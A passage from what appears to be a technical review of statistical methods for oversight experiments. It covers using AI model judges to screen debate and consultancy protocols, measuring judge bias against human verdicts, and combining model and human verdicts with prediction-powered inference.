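Keeping several protocols recovers much of the loss. If the four with the best model scores advance to human testing, with 300 verdicts on each, the one that does best with people is on average nearly 8 points above the mean. The best of all 20 would still be among those dropped about a third of the time.

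The 0.6 figure is an assumption, and the evidence suggests that the true correlation depends heavily on the judge. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better one. They ranked nine systems by each judge's verdicts and by the users' votes. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings place in the same order minus the number they place in opposite order, divided by all 36 pairs.

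The last column of the table translates each tau into the 20-protocol example, on the assumption that the effects are normally distributed.

| Judge | Kendall's tau with human votes | Pairs reversed, out of 36 | Gain in the example (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 8.1 |
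| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 2.4 |

This order would have been hard to guess beforehand, since Haiku, a small, cheap model, matched the voters better than its larger relatives did. Collecting more verdicts from a bad judge didn't help. Luna's verdicts failed to settle on the preferred system in 16 of the 23 pairs where users had a clear preference, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

These numbers are only a rough guide to oversight experiments. Rankings of nine systems are coarse, Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, and the votes show which answer users liked, whereas an oversight experiment measures whether judges pick the correct one. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge they had registered, after seeing results from three of the others. They say the reason was practical, and the registration lets readers see that the judge was dropped.

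A team estimating the correlation for its own judge has to measure it across the protocols it is choosing between. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all answers, the scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the top-scored answer to each prompt captured only 21% of the gain from perfect selection. Much of the correlation arose because some prompts had better answers overall, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and frequent ties reduced the gain further.

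The same problem applies to a screen of 20 protocols on four tasks. If one task is hard for both people and models, their accuracies will correlate across the 80 conditions even if the model's results don't distinguish good protocols from bad ones. The relevant correlation is across protocols within each task.

### Good protocols among the dropped ones

The most serious failure of a screen is wrongly dropping a protocol. Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate but made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, so a team that used Claude as its only screening judge and kept only protocols that improved the judge's accuracy would have discarded debate.

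Royston and colleagues state that screening on an early outcome requires any treatment that truly improves the definitive outcome to improve the early one too. The converse isn't necessary, since the final test will rule out a treatment that slows the disease without prolonging life. For model screening to work in oversight, every protocol that helps people must also help the model judge, while a protocol that helps only models just wastes some human verdicts. Cancer researchers have reason to expect the condition to hold because the disease usually progresses before it kills. No such causal mechanism connects a model's verdict to a person's, and the result with Claude is a counterexample.

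Their trials also set a lenient threshold at the start. Royston and colleagues suggest a first-stage significance level of 0.5, which lets through any treatment that is doing even slightly better than the control, and a 95% chance of keeping a treatment that works as well as hoped. A lenient screen can still be useful. The first trial of this kind tested four treatments for ovarian cancer, and its monitoring committee found no reason to continue with any of them after the first stage.

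A team with several dissimilar judge models can keep any protocol that at least one of them ranks highly. This rule would have kept debate, because GPT-5.2 gained significantly from the same debates that lowered Claude's accuracy. Requiring the judges to agree is stricter. When Han and Kim accepted only conclusions that Haiku and Luna shared, seven of eight were right, but 15 of the 23 comparisons had no conclusion. A majority vote of all five judges didn't help either, reaching a tau of 0.78, below the best two judges on their own.

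The judges have to differ from one another, which is hard to arrange. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. Under the standard formula, k correlated judges are worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) independent votes, which comes to 2.2 for these nine. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent.

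Since even different models can share a blind spot, people should also judge a random sample of the dropped protocols. The literature review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) used a similar check. Claude Opus 4.8 screened 2,245 papers and excluded 2,067. Without seeing the model's decisions, two researchers then checked 385 papers, made up of all those the model had kept and a sample of about a tenth of those it had excluded. The model had kept all but one of the papers that the researchers would have included, a recall of 99.1%.

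That figure is probably too high. If the sample had been a simple random tenth of the exclusions, one missed paper would represent about ten in the full set, and recall would be closer to 92%. The sample was stratified, so the right multiplier depends on which group the missed paper came from. Misses found in an audit of dropped protocols need to be scaled up in the same way.

In the 20-protocol example, the four kept protocols would be about 4 points above the overall average with human judges, and the sixteen dropped ones about 1 point below it. Auditing four of the sixteen with 100 human verdicts each would estimate this 5-point gap with a standard error of about 3 points. That could detect a screen that ranked protocols backwards, but it could hardly tell a useful screen from a useless one. Spreading the same 400 verdicts over all sixteen would lower the standard error to about 2.3 points,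 but it would require preparing materials for every protocol. Either audit would mainly show how far to trust the screen, and neither is likely to recover a particular good protocol that the screen dropped.

### Why the winner does worse the second time

The protocol with the best score in a screen is usually both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to later tests. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

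In the example, suppose the model judge's true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 5 points across the 20 protocols, and the team estimates each from its own set of 128 questions. At about 75% accuracy, each estimate has a standard error of 3.8 points, which raises the standard deviation of the measured scores to 6.3 points. The winner's measured lead over the average is 1.87 × 6.3, or 11.8 points. With unlimited questions, its lead would be 7.4 points under the same model, and with people it would be the 5.6 points calculated above. So more than 4 of the 11.8 points came from luck with the questions, and nearly 2 came from an advantage that appears only with the model judge.

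More model verdicts would remove the luck, and using the same questions for every protocol would remove part of it. But in this example, even unlimited verdicts would raise the correlation with human accuracy only from 0.6 to about 0.76, and the winner's lead in human accuracy from 5.6 to about 7 points. Raising that lead further, to 9.3 points, would require a model judge that judges more like people do.

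Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. When the systems used 16 questions to choose between rewrites, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. These systems reused the same questions over many rounds, so a single screen of the same size should inflate scores less.

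The remedy is to report results only from fresh items, meaning items that were not used to make the choice. Hu and Tang found that 64 new questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Fresh items correct the reported gain but do not improve the choice itself. When they used half the questions to choose a rewrite and the other half to confirm it, the final systems were no better than those from keeping whatever scored highest.

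Sometimes the winning protocol has no real effect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an example in which six models from six providers score the quality of students' writing. The models' average score correlated 0.76 with human ratings on a validation set, but it showed a difference between two groups of texts that the human ratings did not (p = 0.47). Human verdicts in a confirmation stage would expose a false winner like this.

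Teams can reintroduce the winner's curse by reusing data from the screen. *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping* (2022) explains that in drop-the-losers trials, pooling patients from before and after the selection overstates the chosen treatment's effect. Using only the later patients avoids the bias but wastes data, and more efficient methods adjust for the selection instead. A team that used a small human pilot to help choose its protocols can likewise either discard the pilot data or adjust for the selection. The same bias arises if the team later combines model and human verdicts on the winner in one estimate. The model verdicts from the screen are inflated because the protocol was chosen for them, so the model should judge a new batch, which is inexpensive.

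The bias is reversed for protocols dropped after screening. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) notes that adaptive trials underestimate the effects of the treatments they drop. Readers of a full list of screening results should therefore expect the dropped protocols to be somewhat better than their scores suggest.

Choosing the best of the confirmed protocols by their human scores brings back a small winner's curse. In the example, the highest of the four human scores would be about 1 point too high on average, even with 300 fresh verdicts per protocol. Reporting all four scores lets readers allow for this.

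### Several tests at once

If the team compares four protocols with the baseline, each at the 5% level, and none of them helps, the chance of at least one false success is about 19% for independent tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.0125.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. It compares the smallest of four p-values with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, and stops at the first failure. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first is significant under Bonferroni. Under Holm the second is also significant, because 0.015 is below 0.0167, but the procedure stops at the third, because 0.03 is above 0.025. Elasky and colleagues applied Holm's method within families of tests they had declared, and their main results remained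 significant.

The correction for multiple testing has to cover only the four confirmatory tests, not all 20 protocols in the screen, because luck in the screen cannot make a false success more likely on fresh questions with new human judges. In drop-the-losers trials, the final test usually includes patients from the earlier stages, so the threshold has to account for every treatment that entered the trial. Wason and colleagues proved that if a threshold controls the error rate at the chosen level when no treatment works, it also does so for every other combination of treatment effects.

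Having already screened out weak protocols does not justify relaxing the threshold. *Type I error rates of multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials* (Bratton, Parmar and colleagues, 2016) shows that the risk of a false success is greatest when treatments improve the early outcome but have no effect on the definitive one, because they pass every interim stage. The equivalent in oversight is a protocol that helps model judges but not people.

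The STAMPEDE prostate cancer trial began with five experimental treatments and a final one-sided significance level of 0.025. If all five had passed the interim stages without prolonging life, the chance of recommending at least one would have been 10.3%. Keeping that chance to 5% would have required a final level of 0.0113. This is slightly more lenient than the Bonferroni level of 0.01 because the five treatments share a control group, which makes their errors correlated. Protocols that share a baseline can also use a slightly more lenient level than Bonferroni, for the same reason.

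A stricter threshold requires more human verdicts. For the same 80% power, four tests with Bonferroni's correction need about 40% more verdicts per protocol than a single test would. Without a screen, the team would test all 20 protocols, and each would need about 90% more verdicts than a single test would.

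## When a model judge is a fit stand-in

Many teams replace human judges with a model after a quick check. People and the model judge the same hundred or so items, and the team reports how often they agree. If the rate looks high, the team uses the model alone from then on. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, observe that high agreement rates are a common justification for model judges, and prove that such a rate is compatible with a wide range of values for both the judge's bias and its correlation with the true scores.

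In their setting, the true score records whether an AI system's answer is good. The same mathematics applies to oversight experiments if the true score instead records whether a person's verdict is correct (1) or wrong (0). With two answers to choose from, a person and a model agree when both are right or both are wrong. The table shows four invented model judges, each of which agrees with people on 82 of 100 items.

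| Judge | Both right | Only the person right | Only the model right | Both wrong | Judge bias (points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 18 | 0 | 20 | −18 | 0.64 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 18 | 2 | +18 | 0.29 |
| C | 71 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 0 | 0.44 |
| D | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

### What an agreement rate leaves open

With judges A and B, all 18 disagreements go the same way, so the bias is as large as 82% agreement allows. Dorner and colleagues' Proposition 2 states the general rule: an agreement rate of r is compatible with a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. (The full upward bias is possible only if people are right no more often than r, since the model can only gain on items that people got wrong. The full downward bias likewise requires people to be wrong no more often than r.)

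The bias could be at its upper limit in one protocol and its lower limit in the other, so agreement alone guarantees that the two are ranked correctly only if their human accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 36 points at 82% agreement. A team would need more than 95% agreement in both protocols to be sure of the ranking when the true gap is 10 points. This is a worst case, and most judges will be well inside the limits, but the agreement rate doesn't show how far inside.

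Judge D has no bias, but its verdicts don't help predict which items people get right. People and Judge D are each right on 90 items, and their verdicts overlap exactly as much as they would if their mistakes were unrelated. This can happen at any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100% (Proposition 8). For example, two judges who are each right 99% of the time and make unrelated mistakes agree on about 98% of items.

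Cohen's kappa deals with cases like D by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Judge D's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of model judges, recommends this correction by default because raw agreement overstated the judges' ability to discriminate by tens of percentage points. But kappa doesn't protect against bias. Judge A has a kappa of 0.58 but scores 18 points too low, while judge C has a kappa of 0.44 and no bias. A team choosing by kappa would therefore prefer judge A.

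A weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Dorner and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns a judge whose answers serve as the answer key. Suppose the judge gets 70 of 100 two-choice questions right. Two systems get the same 70 right, plus 10 more for the first system and 20 more for the second. The first system matches the judge's answers on 90 questions, the 70 that both got right and the 20 that both got wrong. The second matches on only 80. Each additional correct answer counts as a mistake, so the better system gets the lower score.

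Real systems do not improve this neatly, but the effect appears in practice. Llama-3 70B was right on 79% of a standard knowledge test. When its answers served as the key for grading ten leading models, their ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed. Oversight experiments with known answers avoid this particular problem because they grade both people and models against the correct answers. The problem would return if a team moved to questions without known answers and let a model write the key.

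### The bias that does not cancel

Only the difference in bias between two protocols distorts a comparison of them. For debate and consultancy:

model's gap = human gap + (bias in debate − bias in consultancy)

In the reading experiment by Khan and colleagues, the model judge's bias was −12 points with debate (76% against 88% for people) and −24 with consultancy (54% against 78%). The model therefore overstated debate's advantage by 12 points, the difference between the two biases. If its bias had been −24 in both protocols, it would have scored 64% with debate and 54% with consultancy. Its debate score would have been further from the human score, but the gap between protocols would have been 10 points, the same as for people.

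For unaided judges the bias was also −12 points, which is why both kinds of judge put debate's gain over no help at 28 points. The same model was thus a good stand-in for one comparison and a poor one for another within a single experiment. (Khan and colleagues used partly different question sets for people and models, so some of each bias may come from the questions.)

The difference can also work against the better protocol. In Carro and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4's bias was about +21 points with debate and +28 with consultancy, which cancelled most of the advantage debate had with human judges.

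### Testing the bias in each condition

The obvious remedy is to measure the bias separately in every condition. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried this in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. A cheap model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored the answers of five AI configurations to 4,961 prompts, and the more expensive GPT-5 stood in for human raters. They used one configuration to learn how to convert GPT-4.1-nano's scores into GPT-5's, then tested whether the average error was zero on a sample from each of the others.

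The conversion worked for three configurations. For the fifth, which was designed to give poor and confusing answers, the converted scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompts were the same throughout, so the failure came from the kind of answer. Oversight experiments also keep the questions the same while the protocol changes what the judge reads.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 expensive labels per configuration. That is enough to detect an error of 0.31, but protocols differ by much less. Suppose human accuracies are like those in the reading experiment, and there are enough model verdicts to make their sampling error negligible. The difference in bias then has a standard error of 7.4 points with 50 human verdicts per protocol and 3.7 points with 200. Detecting a 12-point difference with 80% power takes about 150 verdicts per protocol. Showing that two biases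 are nearly equal takes more verdicts, about 430 per protocol for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 points. A non-significant result from a smaller sample is not evidence that the biases are equal.

If the model's gap is already certain, the human gap is the only uncertain part of the difference in bias. The human verdicts that measure this difference therefore measure the human gap just as precisely. Testing a model judge on two protocols saves no human judging if those are the only protocols of interest. It is useful when the measured bias carries over to other protocols that people have not judged.

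Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a model judge can be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for one model than for another. He had model judges mark two language models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. He measured the judges by Youden's J, the share of correct answers a judge accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. On the mathematics questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 for one model's answers and 0.52 for the other's. In biology the values were 0.09 and 0.38. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models then produced a confident estimate that favoured the less accurate model.

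Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between them, before trusting a correction shared between them. In an oversight experiment, the corresponding J is how much more often the model is right when the person is right than when the person is wrong. A team that measured its judge on debate and applied the correction to consultancy would be assuming that J is the same in both.

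### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, take a different approach and compare the model with individual people. Their test works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model judge the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher leaves one person out. On each item, the researcher checks how well that person agrees with the remaining people, and how well the model does.
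3. The model beats the person if it does at least as well on a large enough share of items. Formally, that share must be significantly greater than the share on which the person does at least as well as the model, minus a margin ε. The margin allows for the model's lower cost, and is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for multiple tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

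With the stricter margin of 0.1, the test usually needs 100 to 150 items. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompting. With a basic prompt, none passed on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations on which GPT-4 had earlier reached 85% agreement with experts. (The two figures come from different models and scoring, but they do illustrate how much stricter the test is.)

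The test suits labelling work, where the best label is the one most people would give. It suits oversight experiments less well. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the majority verdict scores highest on tasks like these, and a majority is usually more accurate than its members. If three people make independent mistakes and are each right 78% of the time, their majority is right 88% of the time. If they are each right 88% of the time, their majority is right 96% of the time. A model with a perfect score on the test would then have a bias of about +10 points in consultancy (88% against 78%) and +8 in debate (96% against 88%).

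The original test also requires the same people to judge every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement and needs only three human labels per item, from any three people. The method repeatedly replaces one of the three labels with the model's, and the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the models that were better than people and fewer than 5% of those that were worse.

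Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 models and 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 pairings. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a persuasion dataset, where swapping in a model cut agreement from 0.31 to between 0.01 and 0.18. The persuasion result is discouraging for debate, where judges have to weigh persuasive arguments, though debate judges do so to choose the correct answer, which is a different task.

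On a set of photographs with known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test therefore finds models as good as people, as its designers intended. But a stand-in has to make about as many mistakes as people do, so Claude Sonnet 4's 21 extra points would be a fault. Omar and colleagues offer a variant that also rejects models that make a panel too consistent, which would be the better choice here.

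Both tests have two practical limits. First, they need several people to judge the same item, which is possible only when judges read finished transcripts, because judges who question the debaters each get a different transcript. Second, three verdicts on each of 100 items comes to 300 per condition, as many as a direct human test of that condition. Pooling several protocols in one test would take fewer verdicts, but the model could then pass even if its bias differed between protocols.

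### Surrogate endpoints

The early outcomes in the cancer trials that Royston and colleagues describe are surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the formal theory to Prentice, who in 1989 defined a surrogate as valid if a test of "no treatment effect" on the surrogate is also a valid test of no treatment effect on the true outcome.

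Researchers usually check this with four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies to multiple sclerosis. If the protocol is the treatment and the model's verdict the surrogate, they become:

- The protocol affects human accuracy.
- The protocol affects model accuracy.
- Human and model correctness correlate.
- Once we know whether the model was right on an item, the protocol tells us nothing more about whether the person was right.

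The fourth condition is the demanding one, and it has a testable consequence. Suppose people are right with probability a on items the model got right and with probability c on items it got wrong, whatever the protocol. Then:

human gap = (a − c) × model's gap

Since a − c cannot exceed 1, people can never gain more from a protocol than the model does. Khan and colleagues' averages are compatible with this limit, and they fit if people were right on 99% of the items the model got right and on 53% of the rest. But that would require a correlation of about 0.6 between human and model correctness in debates, far above the roughly 0.24 in the COVID-19 debates. Carro and colleagues' averages exceed the limit with Claude Sonnet 4 as the surrogate, because people gained 8.9 points and the model gained 2.4. However, the human figure is so imprecise that chance could explain the violation.

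*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the conditions conceptually important but of limited usefulness. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* reports that single trials generally lacked the statistical power to check the fourth condition. A small study can even pass that check simply because few effects are significant after adjustment in a small sample.

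Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee that a surrogate is reliable. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* includes a warning that the surrogate and the outcome may have common causes. This can produce the "surrogate paradox", where a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, but the treatment still does harm. In debates, question difficulty is an obvious common cause.

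Statisticians therefore turned to collections of trials. Each trial supplies one point on a plot of the treatment's effect on the true outcome against its effect on the surrogate. A regression through the points shows how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the true outcome, and the squared correlation measures the surrogate's trial-level quality. Weir and Taylor distinguish this trial-level correlation from the correlation across individual patients, and quote British guidance that the patient-level association alone is not enough. The regression also yields a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts any benefit in the true outcome.

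For model judges, each point would be a protocol that both people and the model had judged, compared with a common baseline. The correlation across these points determines how useful a screen is, and the example with 20 protocols assumed it to be 0.6. Estimating the correlation precisely takes many protocols. An observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.89 with 10 protocols, from 0.21 to 0.82 with 20, and from 0.39 to 0.75 with 50.

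Each point also has to be reasonably precise. If true human accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, sampling error would shrink a true correlation of 0.6 to about 0.45 with 100 verdicts per estimate, or about 0.54 with 300. Twenty protocols with 300 verdicts each come to 6,000 verdicts, or 900 hours of reading. No team would do this just to avoid testing 20 protocols on human judges, because it requires that same testing. It makes more sense for several teams to pool their human results and run the same judge models on one another's transcripts. The three published comparisons of debate with consultancy are a start, but they used different judges and tasks, and the gap between the two protocols with human judges barely varied across them.

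### Different items, different people

Pooling results assumes that a judge's fitness carries over from one set of items and people to another. Recent evidence casts doubt on this. In *Reliability without Validity*, some judges moved up to 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks, so the report recommends validating a judge on at least two contrasting benchmarks.

The choice of human judges can matter even more. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had all rated. One model judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the aspect of quality, and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. A model judge 64 times as large as the smallest agreed much better with the experts but no better with the crowdworkers.

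The crowdworkers agreed well with one another (a correlation of about 0.62), so carelessness probably does not explain why they disagreed with the experts. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings as poorly as the model did. The crowd's ratings depended partly on the article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary, so they were useless for ranking systems despite their consistency. The reason for the disagreement remains unclear, because this is a single dataset and the experts could see one another's scores before a second round.

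Researchers can run a similar check in oversight experiments by testing whether the panel's accuracy differs between protocols. If it does not, agreement with the panel cannot show that a model judge ranks protocols correctly. The panel also has to resemble the people the result is about. In the COVID-19 study, mainstream judges gained much more from debate than sceptics did, so a model that matched one group's gain would not have matched the other's.

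### What model verdicts cannot reveal

It would be convenient to estimate a judge's bias from its own verdicts and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this is impossible for an important class of biases. They consider judges that compare answers in pairs and may favour long ones. In the standard model, the judge's preference for answer a over answer b depends on

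(quality of a − quality of b) + c × (length of a − length of b)

where c is the bias towards length. If every long answer is a little better than we thought and c is correspondingly smaller, the sum does not change. The verdicts fit both accounts equally well, so no number of comparisons can decide between them. In data from 48 real sets of comparisons, collecting 26 times as many made no difference.

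A statistical package will still produce an estimate of c, but the estimate depends on an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. Xu and colleagues' correction improved the ranking where that was roughly true and made it worse where longer answers really were better. Researchers can test for bias towards the first answer directly, by swapping the order and seeing what changes.

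They found two solutions. One is to use a small set of trusted labels. With ten or more labels, their check never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 decisions, although the data only show that the error rate is below about 6%. The other is to present the same content at two lengths, so that any change in the verdict must be due to length.

Oversight experiments have an answer key, so a team can measure how often its model judge wrongly sides with a longer argument without recruiting human judges. The team could present one debate at two lengths to see how length affects the model's verdicts, but it would need human verdicts to learn whether length affects people in the same way.

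### Agreement as a first filter

Although flawed, an agreement check is an easy way to rule out hopeless judges. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) used one in *Judge's Verdict* to screen 54 models that graded answers against a reference. They first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of three experts, which 36 models achieved. They then compared each remaining model's kappa with the kappas between the experts, which left 27. The second step, which required no new human labels, was necessary because a judge can correlate almost perfectly with people while being consistently too harsh.

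The threshold of 0.80 would be far too strict for debates. The experts in that study had clear reference answers and agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.80. A sensible threshold for a debate judge depends on how well two people agree about the same transcript. It should also be lenient, because a judge that predicts individual verdicts badly may still rank protocols correctly.

Some checks need no human judges. A team can show the model each transcript in both answer orders and discard the model if its verdict often changes. This check would have ruled out the small models in Carro and colleagues' study. Repeating the same prompt is not a substitute, because *Reliability without Validity* found two widely deployed judges that gave almost the same verdicts every time and still had a severe position bias.

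If people judge a shared sample, the team should publish the four counts from the table at the start of this section separately for each protocol, since agreement, bias and correlation can all be calculated from them. A hundred items per protocol are too few to establish whether the biases are equal, but they can be enough to show that a judge behaves like A in one protocol and like B in the other, which a single agreement rate of 82% would hide.

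## Combining model and human verdicts in one estimate

The four counts that reveal a judge's bias can also help to correct for it. Suppose a team has 2,200 debates, each on a different question. A model judges all of them, and people judge 200 that the team drew at random. On the 2,000 items without a human verdict, the model is right 76% of the time. The 200 shared items look like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
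|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 140 (70%) | 34 (17%) | 174 (87%) |
| Person wrong | 10 (5%) | 16 (8%) | 26 (13%) |
| Total | 150 (75%) | 50 (25%) | 200 |

The estimate of human accuracy from the human verdicts alone is 87%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The model's 2,000 verdicts have a standard error of only 1 point, but they estimate the wrong quantity, since the judge bias on the shared items is −12 points. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to combine scarce careful measurements with plentiful machine predictions.

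### The model's average plus a correction

Score every verdict 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) then estimates human accuracy as

model accuracy on the 2,000 items + average of (human score − model score) on the 200 items

which here comes to 76% + (87% − 75%) = 88%. The second term is the judge bias with its sign reversed.

This estimate is unbiased however poor the model is. The team drew the 200 items at random, so the model's expected accuracy, m, is the same on both sets of items. If the expected human accuracy is h, the expected value of the estimate is m + (h − m), which equals h. If the model picked the wrong answer every time, both of its averages would be zero and the estimate would be the human average. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same point about a wider class of estimators, where the choice of prediction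 affects precision but does not introduce bias.

In an oversight experiment, PPI estimates how often people like the recruited judges would be right. If the recruits don't represent the people the result is about, for example because too few are sceptics, the team can weight their verdicts. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a version of PPI with survey weights.

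### When model verdicts make the estimate worse

With n shared items and N model-only items, the variance of the PPI estimate is

Var(human − model)/n + Var(model)/N

On the shared items, the difference between the two scores is +1 in 17% of cases, −1 in 5% and 0 in the rest. Its mean is 0.12 and its variance is 0.22 − 0.12², or about 0.206. Dividing this variance by 200 gives 0.00103. The model's verdicts on the other items add 0.76 × 0.24 / 2,000, or 0.00009. The total is 0.00112, and the standard error is its square root, or about 3.3 points.

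The 95% confidence interval runs from 81.4% to 94.6%. With only the 200 human verdicts, it would run from 82.3% to 91.7%. Adding 2,000 model verdicts made the interval about 40% wider.

PPI is meant to help because the human sample has to estimate only the model's errors, which should vary less than the outcome itself. Here they vary more. Human correctness has a variance of 0.87 × 0.13, or 0.113, and subtracting the model's score raises it to 0.206. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the condition for plain PPI to beat the human verdicts alone when model verdicts are plentiful:

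Var(model) < 2 × Cov(human, model)

The covariance is the share of items both got right minus the share expected by chance, or 0.70 − 0.87 × 0.75 = 0.0475. Twice that is 0.095, well below the model's variance of 0.1875. At these accuracies, the person and the model would have to agree on more than about 87% of items for plain PPI to help, but they agree on 78%.

### Power tuning

The remedy is to give the model's verdicts less weight. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, write the estimate as

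human accuracy on shared items + λ × (model accuracy on model-only items − model accuracy on shared items)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The bracket is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. Its variance is

Var(human)/n + λ² × Var(model) × (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ × Cov(human, model)/n

This is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point is at

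λ* = Cov(human, model) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(model)]

In the example, λ* is 0.0475 / (1.1 × 0.1875), or about 0.23. The estimate becomes 87% + 0.23 × (76% − 75%) = 87.2%, with a standard error of 2.26 points and an interval from 82.8% to 91.7%. Choosing λ this way is called power tuning.

The weight is small because people's accuracy differed by only about 25 points between the items the model got right (93.3%, or 140 of 150) and those it got wrong (68%, or 34 of 50). A difference of one point in model accuracy therefore predicts a difference of only about 0.25 points in human accuracy. Dividing by 1 + n/N lowers this to 0.23 to allow for sampling error in the model's 2,000 verdicts. The model did one point worse on the shared items than on the others, which suggests that the shared items were slightly harder than average. Plain PPI adds a full point to the human figure to correct for this,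 but the data support adding only about a quarter of a point.

The improvement is still small. Lowering the standard error from 2.38 to 2.26 points is equivalent to adding about 21 human verdicts. The 78% agreement rate makes the model verdicts look more useful than they are, because chance alone would produce 68.5%. The correlation ρ is 0.33, so ρ² is about 0.11. At the best weight, the variance falls by the fraction ρ² / (1 + n/N), which is just under 10% here and cannot exceed ρ² even with unlimited model verdicts.

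Power tuning also changes which model judges are worth using. The table applies the formulas to the four invented judges A to D, each of which agreed with people on 82 of 100 items. It assumes 100 human verdicts and unlimited model verdicts.

| Judge | Judge bias (points) | ρ² | Best weight | Standard error, human verdicts only | Standard error, plain PPI | Standard error, tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
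| A | −18 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| B | +18 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Judge A is the most useful for the combined estimate, although its verdicts are 18 points too low on average. The human verdicts remove any constant bias, so a judge's usefulness depends on how well it predicts which items people get right. Judge C would have been the better choice for replacing people.

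In practice, the team has to estimate the weight λ from the same data. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that in large samples the tuned estimate is at least as precise as the human verdicts alone. In very small samples, error in estimating λ can reduce precision by more than the tuning improves it.

### An old idea from survey research

Survey statisticians have used these formulas for decades. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that plain PPI is algebraically identical to an estimator published in 1976, and that the tuned version is the generalised regression estimator, with λ as a regression slope. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) traces the design to the theory of double sampling, which is nearly a century old. In double sampling, researchers take a measurement that is easy to obtain on a large sample and one that is harder to obtain on a smaller subsample.

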